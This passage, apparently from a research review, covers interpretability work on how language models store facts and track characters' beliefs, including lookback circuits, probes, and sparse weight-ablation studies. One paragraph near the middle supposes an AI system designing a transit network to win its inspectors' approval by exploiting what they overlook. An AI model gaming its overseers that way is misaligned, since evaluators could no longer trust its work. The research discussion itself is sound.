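More surprisingly, the search found a different second path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These backup paths were longer than the main ones and ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the backup and still get the right answer. Their search takes the longest available jump at every step and doesn't try all combinations, so it probably missed some paths.

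The experiment puts Merkel's unprocessed name into a layer that would normally receive a much richer vector, then tests whether the later layers can still process it. Hochman and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers this way in a normal run, or whether they are left over from training. The depth of the backups also depends on the set-up. When the skipped layers received a frozen copy of Merkel's own vectors instead of the activations for Bill Gates, Llama's backups ended about four layers deeper but were about the same length.

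A layer can be necessary for recalling a fact without storing it. It might join "Angela" to "Merkel", or convert the name into a form that the next layer can use. Hochman and colleagues list such roles, but still conclude that the knowledge is stored across several layers. Their method moves whole layers, attention and MLP together, so it can't be used to distinguish storage from preparation. Their results do support the weaker claim that recall takes several steps, which the model can often carry out in more than one set of layers.

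Even the vector at the end of the path is often not enough for the model to recall a fact. When researchers copied it into all later layers and replaced all earlier activations with those for Bill Gates, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens apparently use information from the name at several depths, not only after the answer is ready.

This may explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If the answer has to pass through several stages, an edit can succeed at any of them, whether or not the fact was stored there. If the backup paths take over when the main one fails, deleting a fact from the early layers might not delete it from the model.

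### One fact in several kinds of question

A database keeps one entry for the capital of France and uses it to answer every query about that capital. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models do the same. They asked OLMo 3 7B about 230 facts at 105 checkpoints in its training, using six formats that included open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. Suppose the model can already name the capital of France when asked an open question, and can handle multiple choice in general. If both formats use the same stored fact, it should also get the multiple-choice question about France right.

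In 47.9% of 1,031 such cases, it did not. The model counted as able to handle a format if it answered reliably on only a quarter of the facts, so some of these failures may come from formats it had only partly learned. Facts that the model could produce in its own words carried over to most other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, while facts that it could only recognize carried over in 3% to 42%.

Elhelo and colleagues then searched three other models for the units involved. For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a mask that selects a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. Switching off the selected units should stop the model from answering correctly in that format. Copying their activations into a prompt without the subject's name should restore the answer. Neither change should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

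Such sets were found for all the relations tested. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the units cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in the intended format and by no more than 8% elsewhere. Copying the activations recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the name.

The sets for different formats don't overlap because each new mask had to exclude the units in earlier masks. More importantly, the masks may mark separate routes to a fact instead of separate copies of it. For example, a head might carry "French" from a shared store to the answer of a multiple-choice question. Switching it off would ruin only that format, and copying its activations would restore the answer, so it would pass all the tests without storing anything. Elhelo and colleagues interpret their results as separate encodings of the same fact, but acknowledge that they haven't established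 how many sets of units encode a fact.

A researcher who disables a fact in one format may leave it usable in another. This is more likely if the model can reason in writing before it answers. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the units for a landmark's country cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the units for some other format did the opposite, cutting accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% with reasoning. When it reasons in writing, the model seems to use units that it doesn't need for direct answers.

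### When the consequences don't follow

An edit that really replaced a fact should also change what follows from that fact. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. Niu and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Yao and collaborators. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Edited models passed about 50% of such tests, but about 90% of tests that simply reworded the edited fact.

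Niu and colleagues added two tests that need no chain of reasoning. The first reverses the fact, so a model edited to name Rome as Canada's capital should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. The second uses synonyms, so an edit that changes the model's answer about what a dentist does for a "toothache" should also change its answer for "tooth pain". They report that existing editing methods are even less robust on these tests, and that ROME fails both.

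One reason could be that the model never derived the consequence from the fact. If its training text said directly that Humphrey studied in Dublin, it may have learned the city and the university separately, and editing one would then leave the other unchanged. Another is that an edit may take effect in an earlier layer than the old fact rather than replace it. Benz and colleagues looked at the top-ranked words in each layer of GPT-2 XL for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". Before any edit, the first word that pointed to South Africa appeared at layer 39. After ROME had written "Germany" into layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. They would have expected a genuine replacement to appear at about the same depth as the original. This is a single example, but it suggests that the model doesn't process the new fact the way it processed the old one.

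Edits do affect some related features, such as the Italian and Roman ones that Friedman and Song found after changing the Eiffel Tower's location. But with a 50% pass rate, you can't reliably predict what the model will infer from the changed fact. The pass rate is weaker evidence about where the original fact was stored, because a poorly made edit could fail in this way even if the fact was stored in one place.

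### A range of layers and a token

The location that Meng and colleagues found has held up in at least one demanding test. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in models that don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. In an ordinary model, the last token of "Space Needle" is the first with access to the whole name, which could be the only reason it matters so much. In a diffusion model, the first token has access to the whole name too.

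Park and Jo still found the strongest early effect at the subject's last token, in the early-to-middle MLPs, both in two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and in the ordinary models they paired with them. Dream's agreement isn't very surprising, because its training began from the weights of an ordinary model, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even among facts that both models in a pair answered correctly with similar confidence. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as that of its partner, Llama 3 8B.

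They also compared tracing with editing, by editing four layers at a time and moving up through the network. In LLaDA, edits worked better in layers with stronger tracing effects, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow the same pattern. Noisy tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream, because a gradient-based method and an ablation-based method both agreed closely with tracing in both models.

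The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, as Meng and colleagues had done. Averages can correlate across layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help identify the best layer for editing it.

A failed edit doesn't show that the location was wrong, either. When Park and Jo edited the same layers of LLaDA, their success rate fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. They then changed how they calculated the edit to also account for half-finished answers, and success on four-token answers rose to 73%.

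The evidence still places a fact in a range of layers, usually in the first half of the network, and at a token position, the end of the subject's name. The range varies between models, the peak within it moves with the wording, and other layers can often do the same work. Even this location is less useful for removing a fact than it seems. The token position doesn't narrow down which weights to change, because a model applies the same weights at every token. It only indicates when the relevant weights act. In a model with 134 million weights per MLP, a range of eight layers contains more than a billion MLP weights, which the model also uses for every other fact it can recall.

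## How does a language model keep track of what a person believes?

A language model usually has to get a character's belief from its input, unlike the Eiffel Tower's location, and keep that belief separate from the truth. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task, a story in which a character doesn't know something that the reader does.

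In one story from BigToM, a set of such tests for language models, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. The question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher, and the right answer is oat milk. In a matching true-belief version, she sees the swap, so the right answer is almond milk. A model that ignored what Noor saw and reported what was in the pitcher would get only the second version right.

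*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the strongest models match human performance on many theory-of-mind tests. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), accuracy on a false-belief task rose with model size across the Olmo 2 family. But critics of early results found that trivial changes to the test stories could make models fail. Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a model uses a general method or a shortcut, so they have to look at its activations.

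### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a method of this kind step by step, mostly in Llama-3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. They wrote their own stories so that they could change one detail and leave the rest coherent. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The model should answer "beer" when asked "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" and "unknown" when asked the same question about the cup.

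As the model processes the story, it gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks the token as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.

The model then uses these IDs in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It copies the same reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. An attention head at the later token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and copies the payload beside the one that matches. A cloakroom works similarly, with one half of a ticket attached to the coat and the other half kept by its owner.

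For Bob and the bottle, the model needs two lookbacks.

1. While reading the story, it copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer". Together they form the address "first character, first object". The payload beside them is the ID of beer itself, "first drink".
2. The question names Bob and the bottle, so their IDs also travel to the last token of the prompt, where they form the pointer. This matches the address at "beer", and attention brings back "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
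3. "First drink" now becomes a pointer itself. Its address is the matching ID at "beer", and this time the payload is the word. Attention brings "beer" to the last token, and the model outputs it. This is the answer lookback.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object", which matches neither drink. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee", and the model needs a third step, the visibility lookback. It creates a visibility ID at the sentence about observing. One copy stays there as the address, and another goes to the question and the tokens after it as the pointer. The payload seems to be Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model retrieve the drink linked to Carla when the question is about Bob. Prakash and colleagues call this last part speculative. When they stopped the visibility sentence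 from attending to earlier sentences, the model lost information it needed, but with only two characters they couldn't establish exactly what it was.

| Lookback | Pointer | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | "first character, first object", at the last token | the same, at "beer" | "first drink" |
| Answer | "first drink", at the last token | the same, at "beer" | the word "beer" |
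| Visibility | visibility ID, at the question and after it | the same, at the sentence about observing | probably the observed character's ID |

A model processes a text before any questions that follow it. Labelling the drinks as they appear means that the model doesn't have to prepare an answer to every possible question.

### Predicting a wrong answer

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by patching activations from the model's run on one story into its run on a related story (they call this an interchange intervention). They designed each pair of stories so that they could use the account to predict a particular change in the model's answer. Every experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, and they repeated the patching at every layer.

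One experiment tests the answer lookback. Suppose the first drink in a story is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee". In the partner story, Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token of the original run with the one from the partner run. After layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector carried the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this because at those layers the vector carries "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

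They tested the binding lookback by swapping the order of the two sentences. They then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the reordered story. Because the words were the same, only information about order could make a difference. Replacing these vectors at layers 33 to 38 flipped the answer to the other drink. In a third experiment, they changed the IDs at the characters and objects while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed, and found an effect between layers 20 and 34. When they didn't hold those vectors fixed, the effect disappeared, as expected, because the pointer and the address then changed together and still matched.

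The experiments on the visibility lookback used pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could observe the other. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence from one story to the other changed the model's answer when done between layers 10 and 23. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only copying both sets worked, which suggests that the pointer and address have to match there.

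The same copying experiments gave the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. But of the 15 models Prakash and colleagues tried, only these two and Llama-3-70B got more than 80% right both with and without visibility sentences. None of these three models consistently solved three-character stories with visibility sentences. Qwen2.5-14B did solve three-character stories without visibility sentences, and the binding and answer lookbacks appeared there too.

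The prompt also included the rule that characters believe only what they have done or could observe. The experiments therefore show how a model applies this rule to a story, but not where its weights store the rule when the prompt doesn't include it.

### A few directions

Copying a whole vector shows which token and layer hold a piece of information. To find out how much of the vector that information takes up, Prakash and colleagues collected vectors from 500 examples, computed the main directions along which they varied, and trained a mask to select as few of these directions as possible. In Llama-3-70B, replacing only the selected directions also produced the predicted answers. They didn't run this test on the other two models because of the computing power it required.

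Within one kind of story, an ordering ID therefore takes up a low-rank subspace, a small set of directions within the vector. In preliminary tests on BigToM, the pointer for the answer lookback appeared at layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before, but in very different directions. A researcher who found the directions in one kind of story might miss the same information in another.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, measured this in smaller models. Their texts state a belief and a fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about what is true. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they trained sets of eight directions so that swapping activations along them between two runs would change the answer.

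At the colour word, the directions that controlled the answer about Anna also controlled the answer about reality, and vice versa. Each set was 87% to 95% as strong on the other question as on its own. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot, because it holds a colour without specifying whose view it is. When the model had to infer Anna's belief from a description of what she had seen, it stored the result in largely the same slot.

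The model selects between Anna's view and reality at the end of the question, using what is called a router. Inserting activations there from a text about a different object in a different colour made the model switch from the true colour to the believed one, or back, in every case, and it never named the other object's colour. Deleting the belief router's directions from OLMo 2 7B cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. The router for reality used a nearly separate set of directions.

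This is strong causal evidence of where the models track beliefs, at least for sentences like these. The test set was small and used a few fixed templates, and the unmodified base models needed worked examples in the prompt to answer reliably about reality. The deletion removed directions from activations but didn't identify which weights produce them, and damaging the weights is a separate test.

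### Beliefs in the text, facts in the weights

If Bob's bottle contains tea instead of beer, the model gives a different answer using the same weights. The weights supply the procedure for assigning the IDs, copying them and finding the match, and the model gets everything specific to Bob from the text.

In Geva and colleagues' account, recalling a fact also ends with attention retrieving the answer from an earlier token, but early MLPs first have to add information about the Eiffel Tower at that token. For Bob's belief, the answer is already in the text, at "beer", so it makes no sense to look for an MLP that stores it, though it makes some sense to look for the MLPs that store the tower's location.

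Editing an association also can't remove such a belief. Someone would have to disable the procedure, which has other uses. Dai and collaborators had already found that models use ordering IDs to match ordinary things to their properties, for instance to keep a blue cup apart from a green bowl. This matching, called entity tracking, is useful even when no one's beliefs are involved. A model without it would struggle with recipes, contracts and most stories.

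In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele and colleagues tested how widely the mechanism is shared. Each text gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. They trained directions to control the answer for one of these contexts and applied them to the others. On their scale, 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means as good as in the context used for training. The averages for three models of about three billion parameters were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89. The first two are only just above 0.7, the threshold they had set in advance for calling the mechanism shared. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the rest, but beliefs didn't stand out from the other contexts.

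If larger models work the same way, disabling this router to stop a model from tracking beliefs would probably also damage its handling of fiction, hypotheticals and the past. To study reasoning about minds specifically, researchers need control stories that have the same structure but involve no minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes one in which a bus now leaves an hour later, but the printed schedules still show the old time. A question about the schedule, like one about Noor, requires the model to set aside what is now true.

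The companion paper also found that models don't keep these values in a lasting store. When the text mentioned an object again, that object's colours were only slightly easier to read out at that point than another object's, and about 16 sentences of filler removed the difference. Models could still answer questions about both objects, apparently by going back to the source when a question required it, much as in a lookback.

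Controlling what a model reports about a text doesn't necessarily control what it concludes from the text. In one experiment, the text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never the person it named. In Falcon3-3B, the same kind of swap also changed the person about half the time. Such mismatches resemble the failed ripple effects after fact editing, where a model gives the new answer but doesn't draw its consequences.

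### Reading a belief with a probe

Before anyone had described lookbacks, researchers used probes to look for beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For every attention head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view and another to predict whether it was true from that of a reader who knows everything. The probes for the reader's view worked on many heads. For Noor's view, the probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

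When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B false-belief questions directly, it got only 33% right, while guessing between the two options would give 50%. It usually answered with the truth instead of the character's belief, even though information about that belief was readable in the model.

They then steered the model by pushing the best heads along the directions the probes had found. The direction for Noor's view alone made almost no difference, with accuracy on false beliefs slipping from 33% to 30%. A direction from a joint probe, towards "true for Noor and false for the reader", raised false-belief accuracy to 66%. True-belief accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but the model still improved overall, because the share of stories where it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%.

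The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less convincing. Steering raised its false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of cases where it got both the false-belief and true-belief versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mostly to have made the model give the outdated answer more often, whether or not the character had seen the change. A higher score on false beliefs is weak evidence of better belief tracking unless the model also keeps answering the true-belief questions correctly.

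The direction found with belief questions also improved Mistral-7B's answers to questions about what a character would do next. Its accuracy on the false-belief versions rose from 30% to 40%, so the probes had found something more general than the wording of one task.

It is uncertain how general these findings are. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, found that probes read other people's beliefs better in larger models and especially in fine-tuned ones. But changes to the prompt affected the results, even when they should have helped the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the reader's view as fairly stable and the character's belief as fragile. The model might lose track of the belief when the wording changes, or it might represent the belief in directions that the original probe doesn't cover. Prakash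 and colleagues' BigToM results make the second explanation plausible, because the model represented the same kind of information in different directions there.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended probing to models that process video. It trained linear probes on the models' attention heads and found many heads from which a probe could accurately read the protagonist's belief. Zhu and colleagues found fewer in Mistral-7B, but the inputs and tasks also differed, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

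A probe can be perfectly accurate at one token even though the model makes its choice at another. In Qwen2.5-7B, Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the colour word to tell whether the colour came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. The probe was right every time at every layer from 1 to 28, but the directions that controlled the answer at that word didn't distinguish belief from reality.

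A powerful enough method for reading activations can also do part of the reasoning itself. *CoSToM* (2026) copies activations from a model processing a dialogue into a second copy of the same model, which then answers questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. If the activations carry enough of the dialogue, the second copy could work out what a speaker wants even if the first had not. A correct answer therefore shows that the information was available, but not that the first copy had already inferred the desire. Linear probes have much less of this problem because they can do so little computation.

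### Desires, intentions and plans

*CoSToM* is unusual in studying more than belief. The questions in the lookback experiments are about what a container holds, and those in the router experiments are mostly about something's colour. Predicting what Noor will do requires knowing what she wants as well as what she believes. If she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will pour from it when she wants to serve oat milk but should look elsewhere when she wants almond milk. None of the circuits above combines belief and desire, let alone deals with bluffing, persuasion or a plan that depends on someone else's plan.

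This gap matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal. An AI system that designed a transit network to win its inspectors' approval would need to know what generally impresses people and what they overlook, as well as what the text says each inspector believes. That general knowledge may not appear in any prompt, and presumably comes from the weights, as facts do. So the contrast between beliefs in the text and facts in the weights applies to particular characters' beliefs, but not to everything a model knows about people.

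*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model that correctly states what another person thinks doesn't always behave in a way that fits that prediction. It calls the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. The circuits described here explain short answers of the literal kind.

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links this to more robust performance. A model that has written "Noor didn't see the swap, so she still thinks it is oat milk" can copy the answer from its own text. It still has to work out the belief to write that sentence, but it can spread the steps over many tokens, so the layer ranges measured on one-word answers may not apply.

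## Can social reasoning be knocked out by damaging a few units or weights?

Steele and colleagues stopped a model from answering questions about beliefs by deleting a few directions from its activations. Removing an ability permanently requires changing the weights, and in one experiment, changing a tiny share of them seemed to be enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* that theory-of-mind scores fell sharply when they altered about 0.001% of a model's weights. The Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of them work, announced that a journal version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025.

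Petrova (2025) wrote in a news report on the work, *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, that social reasoning comes from an "exceptionally small and specialized subset" of the weights. If that is right, the hypothesis that facts are more concentrated than social reasoning may be backwards, and a developer who wants a model without social reasoning might only need to remove those weights.

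### Choosing the weights

Wu and colleagues used two standard kinds of false-belief story. In one, James leaves his car keys in a drawer and goes for a run. While he is out, Linda moves them to a key cabinet. The model should predict that he will look in the drawer. In the other, someone reads the label "chocolate" on a closed bag of popcorn. Each kind has three control versions in which the character isn't mistaken. For example, James sees Linda move the keys, or she leaves them in the drawer.

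To find the weights that matter most for these stories, they estimated how much the model's loss would rise if each weight changed a little. The loss, L, is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability. For a small change δ to the weights θ, it is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the slope of the loss and H, the Hessian, describes its curvature. Late in training the average slope is close to zero, so the curvature term decides how much damage a change does. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only the entries on its diagonal, one per weight, and estimated them with a quantity called the Fisher information:

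F_j = (1/n) Σ (g_ij)²

The sum runs over the n stories, and g_ij is the slope for weight j on story i. Suppose one weight has slopes of +3 and −3 on two stories, and another has +1 and −1. Both pairs average zero, but the first weight has a Fisher value of 9 and the second a value of 1, so the first counts as more sensitive.

In each weight matrix, the researchers selected the most sensitive weights, a fraction they call κ. Altering all of these lowered the theory-of-mind scores but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. So they ranked the weights again using C4, a large collection of web text, and left unchanged any weight that was in the top κ on both lists. For example, with κ at 0.003%, a matrix of 16.8 million weights has about 500 on each list. If 200 were on both, they would alter the other 300. They set each altered weight to the average of the unselected weights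 in its matrix, which is usually close to zero, so this is nearly the same as deleting it.

They tried 25 values of κ, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and for each model reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind scores most. In Llama 3 8B this was 0.003%, or up to about 200,000 weights. That is a tiny share of the model, but about ten times as many numbers as it takes to specify the rank-one fact edit in the earlier example.

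### What the damage did

The table shows six of the 15 models Wu and colleagues tested. Scores are averaged over the two kinds of false-belief story and over the six kinds of control. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | κ | False-belief score, before → after | Control score, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
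| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.003% | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 0.0002% | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.0016% | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.004% | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0.0026% | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 0.0004% | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

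In three of these models, the false-belief score fell by half or more. Altering the same number of random weights had almost no effect, so it matters which weights are altered. But across all 14 models other than Jamba, the average false-belief score fell from 41 to 32 and the average control score from 63 to 50. Both fell by about a fifth, so on average the damage wasn't specific to false beliefs. Scores fell in 12 of the 14 models even on the control in which Linda leaves the keys where they are, which a model can answer without distinguishing James's belief from the truth.

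Trying 25 values of κ and reporting the worst result on the same test also makes the effect look larger than it is, because the worst result partly reflects chance. In the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, the smallest κ did the most harm, which is odd if larger values remove more of a social module, although the list of spared weights also grows with κ. In the instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B, even the worst κ left the overall average almost unchanged, at 38.1 instead of 38.3.

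The models also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 16% to 21% in the three models with the steepest false-belief losses, though Wu and colleagues call the changes marginal. Sparing the most sensitive weights for C4 doesn't protect weights that rank just below the cut-off, or weights that matter a lot for following a story but only occasionally for predicting web text.

### Position and attention

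Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models represent word order. An attention head compares the current token's vector (the query) with an earlier token's vector (the key). Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) to make this comparison depend on the distance between the two tokens. RoPE splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at token 12 and the key at token 9, the rotations partly cancel, and the only positional information left in the comparison is the gap of three. Some pairs rotate more per token than others.

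Models with RoPE tend to have unusually strong activations in a few of these pairs, often ones that rotate slowly. The sensitive weights in the matrices that compute queries and keys cluster around the same pairs, so altering these weights disturbs the comparison that every head makes before it copies anything.

The clearest change was at the first token of the text. Many heads put most of their attention on this token, which is called an attention sink because it seems to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Where the sink had shifted, the average angle between the query and the first token's key widened from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, and the key became 7% shorter. Using the published averages, these changes lower the dot product of the query and key by about a fifth, and the attention goes to other tokens. When Llama 3 8B processed the opening of *The Waste Land*, one head that had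 attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

If this account is right, the damage should also affect tasks that have nothing to do with people, and it does. Wu and colleagues asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens, and most damaged models did much worse, especially on longer passages. The scoring was lenient, since it counted how many of the original tokens appeared in the output in any order. Most damaged models also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

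MMLU scores fell more in business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies than in global facts and high-school mathematics, where some scores rose. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that stored knowledge survived. The pattern may be some evidence that facts depend less on these weights than social reasoning does, but the subjects also differ in question length and in how well the models did initially. A fair comparison would need a second set of weights, chosen in the same way from factual questions.

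Jamba was the one model whose theory-of-mind score didn't fall at any value of κ. It combines attention with a different way of processing text and doesn't use RoPE. The method still found a sparse set of sensitive weights in Jamba, but it would do so in any model, because some weights always rank highest. Jamba's starting score was about as good as the others', so a model can pass these tests without depending on a few fragile weights to handle position. But Jamba is only one model, and it differs from the rest in more than RoPE.

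Wu and colleagues' explanation fits the evidence, but a more direct test would be to restore the original attention pattern in a damaged model and see whether its theory-of-mind score recovers. They didn't run that experiment.

### Why sensitivity isn't storage

A weight can be very sensitive without holding any of the knowledge in question. Suppose a network computes

y = a × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀)

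The thousand weights w contain what the network has learned, and a single weight a scales the result. Let every x and a equal 1, and let every w equal 0.01, so that y is 10. The slope of y is 10 for a but only 1 for each w. Fisher information uses squared slopes, so a's score is 100 times that of any w. Setting a to zero makes y zero, while setting one w to zero lowers y by only 0.1%. A researcher who looked only at sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the knowledge is in a, which only scales the result.

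The opposite mistake is possible too, because backup paths like those that Hochman and colleagues found for facts can make damaged storage look unimportant.

A model that tracks Bob's beer with a lookback has to match a pointer to an address through attention, and a small error in the matching could make the answer wrong even if all the information about Bob were still there. The results from Wu and colleagues fit this kind of fragility better than the idea that 200,000 weights contain what the model knows about minds.

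### Borrowing a method from brain imaging

Another line of work starts from activations. Neuroscientists have long used functional localizers to find the parts of a person's brain that support an ability. The person reads two sets of stories in a scanner, matched as closely as possible except that only one set requires the ability. For theory of mind, one set is about false beliefs and the other is about outdated photographs, maps or signs. The regions that respond more to the belief stories form that person's theory-of-mind network.

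AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same method to language models. Each unit was one number in a layer's output vector. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total. They gave each model both sets of texts, ranked the units by how much more active each was for the target set, and zeroed the top 1%.

This worked well for language in general, where they compared sentences with strings of made-up words. With the selected 1% of its units removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with the same number of random units removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing as little as 0.125% of the units, again the selected ones, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, on average across ten models.

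To select units for theory of mind, AlKhamissi and colleagues used ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, the same sets that work for people. They then tested ten models on questions about where a character thinks an object is. Removing the selected units hurt performance more than removing random ones in only four models, including Mistral 7B. Phi-3.5 Mini showed no difference. The results for the other six models don't prove that they lack such units, because ten stories may be too few for a language model, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the study used only one theory-of-mind benchmark.

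Also, as in the first section's four-neuron example, setting some of these units to zero can weaken a feature without removing it, and can distort other features.

### Twenty models and eight localizers

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) repeated the experiment with far more material. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new stories modelled on those from earlier brain-imaging studies. The stories covered false beliefs and desires, irony and deception, moral intentions, and money games. In one game, a player means to offer half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and the other player angrily rejects it. The target question is what the second player believes, and the control question is how much money he ends up with.

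The researchers built eight localizers from these four sets. Four used one set each, one combined all the sets, and three selected only units that responded more to every kind of target story than to every kind of control. Each localizer selected at most 1% of a model's units. For comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of units whose activity differed least between target and control stories.

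They did this in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the ability to work out what someone means beyond the literal words. They expected the two abilities to rely on shared mechanisms. Across 48 models, scores on the two correlated at 0.68, though general ability could explain part of the correlation.

The table gives the effects averaged over models and localizers. They are regression coefficients, not percentage points, and larger numbers mean more harm.

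| Ability tested | Harm compared with the intact model (95% interval) | Extra harm compared with the control ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

Removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores, but removing the control units did about three quarters as much damage. If the coefficients are on a log-odds scale, as is usual for this kind of regression, a model that starts at 70% would fall to about 66% without the control units and to about 64.5% without the selected ones. Choosing theory-of-mind units therefore accounts for a little over one percentage point of the drop.

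Some of the shared damage may come from setting units to zero, which can push the activations far from their normal range if a unit's value is usually well above or below zero. The paper lists this as a limitation. Replacing each unit's value with its average would have disturbed the activations less.

The extra harm came mainly from removing the units picked out by the false-belief and money-game localizers. Removing the units picked out by the irony and deception stories did no reliable extra harm, even though those stories had seemed especially relevant to pragmatics. The researchers call this puzzling. The choice of units also depended on the statistical rule used. For the belief stories, the ordinary and strict rules agreed on about half of the units, yet removing either set had a similar effect. This doesn't look like a sharply bounded module, since the set of units can change this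 much without changing the result.

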